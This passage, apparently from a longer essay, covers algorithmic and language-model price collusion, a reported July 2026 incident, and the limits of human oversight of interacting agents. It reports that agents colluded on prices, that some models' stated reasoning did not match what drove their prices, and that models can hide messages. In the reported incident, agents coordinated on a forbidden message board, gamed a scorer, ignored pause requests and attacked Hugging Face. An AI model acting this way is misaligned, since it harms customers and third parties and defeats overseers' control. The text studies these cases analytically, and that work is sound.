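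Dependence on people has never been enough to make institutions treat them well. Slave economies depended completely on the people they brutalised. States also support many retired people whose work they no longer rely on, although retirees can vote and often have adult children who work. Kulveit and colleagues make the narrower claim that dependence on people has limited how badly they are treated, because systems that fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly people would lose influence if the dependence ended.

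Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat technology as the driving force and leave out resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would restrain it, and a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it. Borrowing an image from a history of warfare, he compares a new technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go through.

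The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, but they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. They say much less about how a backlash might succeed. Jedlička does not estimate how strong resistance would be. Workers and voters can slow automation for years without reversing it, and a country that resists may still lose business to one that doesn't.

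### Where firms keep people and where they don't

Stock trading comes closest to the argument's prediction, since firms removed people from individual trades. But the American rule on pre-trade limits applies to every broker, so a broker that complies doesn't fall behind its American rivals, as in the shared-rule column of the payoff table.

Most companies that used language-model agents in 2025 had not gone nearly as far. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers named reliability as their biggest challenge, which suggests that many kept people involved because the agents made mistakes. That reason will weaken as agents improve, and it does not keep people involved where customers care more about speed than reliability.

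AI companies are a harder test, because they have the best agents and compete fiercely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found that the company was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that people remained involved, and it found no significant end-to-end acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute.

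That figure counts against the idea that competition has already pushed people out of AI development. It is less informative about sidelining, because it doesn't show how much difference those people made. It also covers only one company at one time. A rise or fall over several years would be better evidence of competitive pressure.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, put more weight on AI's contribution, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November and that Kavukcuoglu said people would keep oversight of the process.

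His account is more bullish than the October report, though people could still steer most of the changes even if AI helped a great deal with each model. But if models appear every week or two, a day of human review takes up a larger share of the time between releases. The company has promised to keep people in the process, but not that they will have time to change much.

None of this evidence compares firms that kept human approval with rivals that dropped it, so it can't show how much business a firm would lose by keeping it. The premise that firms fall behind competitors by keeping people is well supported for high-speed trading, but for most other work it is still a forecast.

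### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

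Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

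All three leaders publicly favour human control, but that is weak evidence of what their companies will do. Both firms in the payoff table would also prefer a market in which everyone kept people, yet both remove them. Stronger evidence would be a company that accepted slower releases to keep human approval while its rivals did not, or that supported a rule binding all of them.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable for a single car, but harder to maintain for a company that delegates hiring, purchasing and planning as separate tasks. The boards Critch describes give up one meeting after another because each one slows the company down, and they never vote to let AI govern them.

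## Collusion among pricing, trading and language-model agents

Competition can push companies to let software make decisions that people used to make, but competition may then weaken. If rival sellers' programs learn to keep prices high, the sellers profit at their customers' expense. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes an American antitrust official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

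### What counts as collusion

Hammond and colleagues use the term AI collusion for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In the classic case of collusion, firms secretly and illegally agree to charge high prices. AI collusion need not be secret, intentional or illegal. A simple pricing program may have nothing we could call an intention, and existing law may not forbid what it does. Agents that share a goal, rather than compete, also collude if they help each other reach it in a way that people did not want.

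Competition law mostly targets agreements. Two sellers who each keep prices high, expecting the other to do the same, usually break no law unless they have agreed to do so. Economists instead look for a threat against sellers who cut prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments gives each seller a reason not to cut its price. High prices alone don't prove collusion under this definition, because the sellers may just have set them badly.

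Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate about it and tacit if they don't. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will apply to AI agents, whose communication can look very different from human communication.

### Two petrol stations and the value of patience

Tacit collusion can pay even for sellers who care only about their own profit. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each charges either 4 or 6 cents a litre above cost. A station sells 12,000 litres a day, minus 2,000 for each cent of its own markup, plus 1,000 for each cent of its rival's. The table shows a station's daily profit.

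| | Rival adds 6 cents | Rival adds 4 cents |
|---|---|---|
| **Station adds 6 cents** | €360 | €240 |
| **Station adds 4 cents** | €400 | €320 |

If the stations competed for only one day, this would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each would add 4 cents. But they compete every day. Suppose each adds 6 cents as long as both did so the day before, and otherwise switches permanently to 4 cents. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger, and Keppo and colleagues use it in their model. A station that undercuts its rival gains €40 on the first day and loses €40 every day after.

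Whether undercutting pays depends on patience. Let δ be the value today of one euro earned tomorrow. The later losses are worth 40δ / (1 − δ) today, which is at least as much as the €40 gain if δ is at least ½. More generally, high prices can last if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N),

where D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit when both keep prices high, and N the profit when both compete.

Hardly any business values tomorrow's profit at only half of today's, so nearly every pair of petrol stations meets this condition for collusion. In practice, they must also settle on the same plan without discussing it, and each must notice when the other departs from it. Software has an obvious advantage in noticing. Over a 30-day month, a station that undercuts its rival gains €40 for each day before the rival responds and loses €40 for each day afterwards, so undercutting pays only if the rival takes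 more than 15 days to respond. Undercutting a program that checks prices every few minutes gains almost nothing. Faster reactions can therefore keep prices high even if the programs are no cleverer than the people they replaced.

Additional sellers make collusion harder. If all sellers offer the same product and an undercutter wins every customer for one round, δ must be at least 1 − 1/n for n sellers, which is 50% for two sellers, 67% for three and 80% for five. The threshold rises because each seller's share of the high profits shrinks while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

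### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could learn such a scheme by themselves. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table with its estimate of how profitable each price will be in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. After each round, the program updated one of them:

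new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. The programs also tried random prices, but less often over time. They started with no knowledge of the market and had no way to communicate except through their prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0%, the level under competition, to 100%, the level if a single firm controlled all the sellers. With two sellers, the programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how they learned and experimented, and averaged 85% in the main version. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

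To find out whether the threat of retaliation kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in response, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. None of the programs learned a grim trigger, a strategy that punishes a single price cut with low prices forever, presumably because a program that experiments would sooner or later cut its price by accident and lock both sellers into low prices.

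The programs also had to put enough weight on future profits, as the theory predicts. In this market, a grim trigger can support the highest prices only if δ is above about 0.4. At 0.35, the programs reached 16%, barely above the 12% they would have got by rounding the competitive price up to the nearest one available. This dependence on δ is good evidence of real tacit collusion. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, programs without memory or foresight also kept profits high. Such programs can't punish rivals, so they had probably just learned badly.

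Critics usually object that Q-learning is too slow for a real shop. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and at one round every five minutes, 500,000 rounds would take nearly five years. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in advance.

Training in advance is of limited help, however, because each pair of programs had learned its own way to collude. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, the profit measure dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its old level. Hanabi agents also did worse with unfamiliar partners, but here customers benefit from the failure to coordinate.

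### German petrol stations after 2017

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which allowed researchers to look for the same effect in a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around 2017. Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the others in ways such as having better managers, so the researchers also used adoption by a brand's headquarters to separate the software's effect from such differences.

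Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, though they should have if the software only found better prices or saved staff time. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. Hammond and colleagues give the 2020 figures as a 28% rise in two-station markets and 9% across all stations that had a competitor. A 28% rise in the margin is much less than a 28% rise in the price. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, it adds about €1.10 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

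Hammond and colleagues think these results strongly suggest that the programs had learned to collude. The results fit that explanation, but nobody observed the programs themselves. Software that quickly matched every price cut could also have produced this pattern without learning anything, because it would have removed the reason to cut prices. Customers would pay more either way, but a regulator would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

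### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need years of practice because it already has general knowledge of markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, which would take about a day at five minutes per round. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit. They saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and wrote notes to themselves for the next round. They could not exchange messages and were not told that their competitor was a machine.

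The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but they rose further under the wording about profitability, where total profits came close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily choose that wording without intending collusion, and a regulator reading it would find nothing to object to.

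Fish and colleagues examined why the agents kept prices high. Of 239 sentences in the agents' notes that mentioned a price war, 221 leaned towards avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier round and inserted sentences about the danger of a price war into an agent's notes. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price by setting low prices for several rounds, and to a high price by setting high ones.

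A later version of the paper repeats the result with GPT-5.2, so it doesn't depend on the weaknesses of an old model. Stanford Computational Antitrust has published another simulation in which two language-model sellers kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. But customers in these simulations follow a fixed formula, and most of these markets have only two sellers, both with the same model, instructions and information.

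Keppo and colleagues tested how much collusion depends on the agents being alike. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and saw their own sales and profits but not the formula for demand. The researchers made agents more or less patient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
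| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

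Most of the differences between sellers reduced prices. A short-sighted seller is more tempted to undercut, and a seller that can't see earlier prices has trouble detecting a price cut and therefore can't credibly threaten to punish one. The Q-learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal through prices. Differences in model size had little effect on the final price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Three sellers reached higher prices than two did, although more slowly, which is a reason not to rely on the simple theory.

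These results suggest that collusion is less likely in a market where every seller uses a different system, but they are less reassuring where most sellers buy from the same few AI companies. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. A firm that wants its agent to compete can therefore give it such instructions, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to.

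Reading an agent's stated reasoning may not be enough to determine whether it is colluding. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its cooperative intent, but its account of its reasoning did not match what drove its prices. The model whose account matched best also kept prices above the competitive level, so an inspector evidently has to check both whether a model's stated reasoning is accurate and whether its prices are competitive.

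When agents can talk, collusion can become explicit. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulation in which sellers had an optional chat channel and one goal, to maximise their total profit. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices. One agent proposed that everyone ask 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price. The instructions described the agents as only a tool for carrying out trades, which may have discouraged them from considering the law. *Institutional AI (2026)* describes an experiment in which language-model firms divided several product markets among themselves even without a direct communication channel. Hammond and colleagues review evidence that models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so being able to read agents' conversations does not rule out secret communication.

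### Trading programs that hold back

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a financial market in which Q-learning programs trade on private information about an asset's value. A trader with such information earns more by buying slowly, because heavy buying pushes up the price. If several traders have it, each is tempted to buy before the others. According to Fish and colleagues' summary of the study, the programs can sustain profits above the competitive level.

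Dou, Goldstein and Ji identify two ways in which this happens. In one, the programs trade cautiously as long as prices behave as expected, and trade aggressively after a price move that suggests one of them has stopped trading cautiously. This is the petrol stations' threat in another form. In the other, the programs all learn from noisy results in the same flawed way, and give up on aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses. This second way involves no threats and is not collusion by the economists' definition, but the investors on the other side of the trades lose in both cases.

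The objection that algorithms learn to collude too slowly is weaker for financial trading than for retail pricing. At one round a second, 500,000 rounds take less than six days, and many markets move much faster. Calvano and colleagues point out, however, that traders usually have less power over prices than shops do, and that their model does not apply to finance without changes. Gary Gensler raised the concern about such collusion when he chaired the SEC. The evidence from Dou, Goldstein and Ji comes from a simulation, and real markets contain many more kinds of trader.

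### Do prices rise when people leave the market?

People collude too, and none of these simulations compares programs with people. In older laboratory experiments that Calvano and colleagues cite, pairs of human sellers often colluded tacitly, but groups of three rarely did and groups of four almost never did. The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested still made more than half of the extra profit possible from collusion when there were four sellers. But some newer experiments found that three or four people can coordinate about as well as the programs did, and Calvano and colleagues say they have no direct comparison between the two.

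*Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, by Tobias Werner, compares pricing programs with human sellers. Werner trained the programs by self-learning and then had people set prices in the same market, varying how many of the sellers were programs. With two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as programs replaced people. With three, programs weakened competition only if most of the sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. Experience therefore seems to matter a good deal, because people who have played the market for a while learn that price wars are expensive, so replacing them with programs weakens competition less.

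In *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (2023), Hans-Theo Normann and Martin Sternberg replaced one human seller with a program they had written to match cooperation with cooperation and price cuts with price cuts. Compared with markets of people only, prices were significantly higher in markets with three sellers but not in markets with four. So even when most sellers are people, one consistent program can be enough for the human sellers to learn to keep prices up.

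The firm with the program also earned less than its human rivals, who benefited from the high prices without doing as much to support them. This complicates the claim that competition drives people out. A firm that uses an agent to save time or wages gains regardless of what its rivals do, but a firm that adopts one only to collude may end up helping its rivals. The German data are consistent with this, since a station in a two-station market gained no margin until its competitor adopted as well.

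People make worse colluders, plausibly because they tend to break off cooperation that is working. This habit held them back in the games with S#, but in a market it protects customers. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that real managers with higher cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Managers with lower skills undercut more, started more price wars and earned less. When a company replaces one of these price-cutting managers with software, its customers no longer benefit from that manager's mistakes.

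On this evidence, collusion tends to grow when programs replace people in markets with two or three sellers, at least when most sellers use similar programs. It grows less, or not at all, when there are more sellers, when the people are experienced, or when the programs can't read each other's signals. The presence of people is therefore one influence among several. In some of Keppo and colleagues' markets, changing the kind of program affected collusion more than any of the laboratory studies suggest a person's presence would. Nobody has yet run an experiment with current language models that compares human, mixed and machine-only markets serving the same customers.

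### The OpenAI message board, July 2026

The best-documented case of unwanted cooperation among agents took place outside any market, during a July 2026 test of several models' hacking skills. OpenAI was testing the models on a set of exercises called ExploitGym and meant the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and organised themselves on a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

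The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had received impossible exercises by mistake, and they looked for a general way to trick the automated scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents risked their own chances of passing to run experiments whose results would help the others. Agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

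OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They kept going because they expected a further check on how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort was pointless even for the agents' own purposes.

People noticed parts of this well before they understood it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how important that was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The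 company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its own involvement on 21 July.

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI with access to over a thousand complete transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers' totals are therefore approximate, but OpenAI's account agrees with METR's on the main events.

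This was explicit collusion by Hammond and colleagues' definition. The agents were not competing for customers, so the economics of price cuts and punishments explains little of it. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams, with the agents carrying teamwork over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. If that is right, an AI company can't assume that agents trained to cooperate on some tasks will cooperate only on those tasks.

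### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the methods governments use against human cartels into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose versions for AI agents.

Sanctions impose a penalty larger than the gain from collusion. For an agent, the penalty could be a lower reward in training, the loss of a communication channel or tool, or exclusion from a marketplace. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers paid a penalty for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The penalty presumably discourages whichever seller raises its price first, because sellers who all charge the same high price are at the average and pay no penalty.

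Deciding whom to punish is harder. Nobody can easily trace a high price to a particular part of a neural network, and a developer could slightly change a banned agent and release it under a new name. Penalising the company that runs the agent avoids this renaming problem, because a company is harder to copy than a program. But the company may then be punished for behaviour it neither asked for nor foresaw.

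Leniency gives each member of a cartel a reason to confess before the others. Suppose two firms each face a fine of €100 million and a one-in-five chance of detection. If both stay silent, each can expect to pay €20 million. If one confesses first and goes free, the other pays the full €100 million. The manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the European truck cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents the same deal, with the greatest benefit for the earliest report, and adding dedicated whistleblower agents.

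They think such a leniency scheme would work particularly well against tacit collusion. That is doubtful for programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, because leniency requires someone who knows there is something to confess, and these programs made no agreement and store only a table of estimated profits. Leniency looks more promising for agents that write to each other, or for the employees who read their logs.

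Calvano and colleagues note that an authority can demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulated version of the industry, which it can't do with a sales manager. But their own results show that such a test could be misleading, because a program that colludes with its usual rival may look fairly competitive in its first rounds with an unfamiliar one. The authority would need to test copies of both programs together, or run the test long enough for the program to adapt.

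Market design can make collusion harder to sustain. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others, who won't find out until it has won. Idowu and colleagues also describe how European regulators got container shipping lines to stop announcing non-binding price increases, and how a fourth mobile operator broke up the French incumbents' coordination in 2012. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that similar measures would work on agents, since collusion fell when there were more sellers and when access to past prices was unequal. But customers also use published prices, so hiding them from competitors could make it harder for customers to find the cheapest shop.

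Governance covers the procedures that people must follow, such as the certification that bidders for public contracts may have to give that they did not consult their competitors. A company could certify the same about its agents, but that would mean little unless someone had checked what the agents sent and received. Firms may also prefer to reveal as little as possible. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because a regulator could treat disclosure as communication with competitors.

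### What competition law reaches

American law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and using software to carry one out is no defence. The harder cases involve competitors who never deal with each other directly but use the same pricing service.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024, arguing that landlords supplied confidential data about their own flats and received recommendations that drew on their competitors' data. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, to train its models on such data only once it is at least a year old, and to accept an outside monitor. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as supporting the theory behind the case. The comparison is loose, because their agents lost access to past prices, while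 RealPage pooled information that competitors could not otherwise have seen.

California went further with Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the price that the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and no longer has to rule out the possibility that the sellers acted independently.

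Neither the RealPage settlement nor the California law clearly applies to the sellers in the simulations. Two shops could each run a language model, show it only public prices and tell it to maximise profit. Even if a court decided that they were using a common algorithm, it would still need evidence of conspiracy or coercion, and there might be none. The same would be true of two petrol stations whose separate programs had learned to punish price cuts.

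Lawmakers could prohibit the high prices themselves, whatever caused them. A court would then have to work out what the competitive price would have been and tell the sellers what to do differently. The second task would be difficult because a court could hardly order a petrol station to ignore a nearby competitor's prices.

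## What human oversight can still do when agents deal with each other

Courts have little to act on when agents keep prices high without any agreement, so much depends on the people who supervise the agents. Companies and lawmakers often call this supervision a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the phrase can make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound kind to the environment. They suggest asking how the person affects decisions and whether there is evidence of that effect.

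### What an overseer needs

To change what agents do, an overseer has to:

- see what they are doing;
- understand it well enough to recognise a mistake;
- decide before the action takes effect;
- get the agents to obey.

Oversight becomes harder when agents deal with each other. An overseer may be able to follow a single agent on one screen, but agents that share work settle much of it between themselves, and an agent from another company doesn't have to reveal its plans or memory. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such systems can fail because one agent does not pass on something another needs. To catch that failure, an overseer would have to notice that a message was missing.

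An agent's stated reasoning can be inaccurate, so an overseer of two agents has two accounts to check against each other and against what happened. No settled standard exists for what multi-agent systems should show people. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), one of the first studies of people who build these systems, describes transparency in them as still under-defined.

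An overseer who spots a mistake can usually stop only their own organisation's agent. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent orders 500 chairs by mistake and the supplier's agent accepts. Switching off the purchasing agent does not stop the delivery. Wilson and colleagues distinguish loops that carry information from loops that carry control. The shop's manager might be "in the loop" in the everyday sense, receiving a copy of every message, but still be unable to change what the supplier's agent does.

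### Reading 70,000 messages

People may not have time to read everything agents send each other. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours to read them, or nearly 15 forty-hour weeks. Fifteen people could finish in a week, but the agents might have completed their work by then. Long files, and messages that make sense only alongside ten earlier ones, would take more than 30 seconds each.

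An overseer could read a random sample instead. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 messages would reveal a problem. Reading 1% of them takes about six hours and gives an even chance of finding at least one of the 70. Reading 5% takes 29 hours and raises the chance to 97%. But if only one message reveals the problem, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it. Sampling can therefore uncover repeated behavior, such as regular use of a forbidden message board, but will probably miss a single bad decision.

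### How supervising agents can wear down the supervisor

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The operator is then least prepared when the machine fails and someone has to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to people who oversee AI agents. An agent often asks its user for permission, and most of the requests are harmless, so the user gets used to approving them quickly. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the user's knowledge fresh. The user may then lack both the attention and the skill to recognise a dangerous request.

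The strongest evidence they cite for a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, some before the centres introduced an AI aid and some after. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured how well the doctors worked without AI, not how well they supervised it. But a doctor who misses more growths unaided is probably less likely to notice one that the AI missed.

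Other evidence is weaker. In a study of 54 people writing essays, those who used a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions as they wrote, but this does not establish a lasting loss of ability. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also quote blog posts and an online comment by people who found checking AI stultifying, but these don't establish how many people feel this way.

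The problem could also reinforce itself. AI companies use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward agents for writing that way, making it even easier for users to approve without thinking. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including the claim that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan. That makes an agent's request harder to judge, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Their argument that agents are changing faster than people can adapt is more persuasive.

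Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records help but don't solve the problem, because people rarely study them closely and a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. Some people expect oversight to become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want, but Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human approval can't produce them if people approve carelessly. These are good reasons to want oversight, but they don't show that tired overseers can provide it.

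Employers can schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks to reduce tiredness. They can also make sure that no one who benefits from an approval is the one giving it. Regular practice without AI may preserve skills, but half a day a week takes up 10% of a person's working time. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Mouloua, people who temporarily took a task back from an automated system were better afterwards at noticing when the system failed.

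Employers can also plant known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance.

### The Überlingen collision

An alert overseer with authority can still make things worse if they don't know what the machines have coordinated. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were on crossing paths over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Each carried a collision-avoidance unit. When two of these units detect a danger, they coordinate their instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller learned of these instructions only if a pilot reported them by radio.

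The table follows BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An automatic alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone the responsible controller in Zurich but can't get through |
| 50 | Both collision-avoidance units warn their crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
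| 36 | The units instruct the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The Zurich controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not notice |
| 8 | The Tupolev's unit calls for a steeper climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, and all 71 people die |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the unit was instructing them to climb. The captain in charge answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU believes the crew would have followed the unit if the controller had not told them to descend first.

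His instruction would have taken the Tupolev below a Boeing that stayed level. But seven seconds later the Boeing's crew received an instruction from their unit to descend too, and the controller did not know. He was also alone at two workstations, dealing with a third aircraft while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert, and nobody had told him. The accident is therefore only partly a case of a person being outside the machines' channel. The BFU lists the late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, the staffing and contradictory rules among the causes.

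In a letter sent after the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2002), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, pointed out that its 1997 training objectives already told pilots to follow the unit if a controller contradicted it. But FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that another international rule left the choice to the pilot's judgement, and that each crew had followed its own country's procedures. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority but also prohibited manoeuvres against the unit's instructions.

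A similar conflict had occurred over Japan in January 2001. A controller's instruction contradicted one from an aircraft's collision-avoidance unit, and the crew manoeuvred against the unit's instruction. Two large aircraft narrowly avoided a collision, and people were injured.

### When people should yield

Under the amended rule (ICAO, 2003), pilots must follow the unit even if a controller tells them to do something else, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may disregard the unit if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a binding regulation, contains the same duty to follow the unit.

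ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons. A controller may not know what instructions the crews have received from the units, and because those instructions are coordinated, a crew that does the opposite of its own may fly into the other aircraft. Safety advice reported by FlightGlobal adds that a controller's radar updates more slowly than the units and is less accurate.

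The rule gives the machines priority for a short time and a single purpose. Pilots still fly the aircraft, and the controller resumes directing it once they report that they are returning to their previous clearance. Yielding to the machines makes sense because there are only seconds to act, the machines have better information, and everyone wants to avoid a collision. Yielding to two companies' agents negotiating a price would make much less sense, because a person usually has time to think and the agents' goals may conflict with the public's.

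Überlingen also suggests that an override should reach every agent involved. The aircraft could have avoided each other if both crews had followed one consistent plan, but one crew followed the controller while the other followed its collision-avoidance unit. If a supervisor cancels one agent's part of a joint plan, the others may carry on with theirs. Someone should therefore decide in advance who yields to whom, and everyone involved needs to follow that rule.

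Even a clear rule works only if people are trained to follow it. Learmount describes another encounter, in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 ignored the collision-avoidance unit's instruction to descend and obeyed a controller's instruction to climb. The other aircraft was also climbing, on its own unit's instruction. They missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

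### What different kinds of oversight cost

Most agents have more time than two aircraft about to collide, so their operators can choose among several kinds of oversight. The table applies some of them to the earlier chain of 20 steps, in which each human approval takes two minutes. The lengths of the pause and the automatic check are only examples.

| Oversight | Time with 5-second steps | Time with half-second steps |
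|---|---|---|
| A log that a person reads afterwards | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| A one-second automatic check at every step | 120 seconds | 30 seconds |
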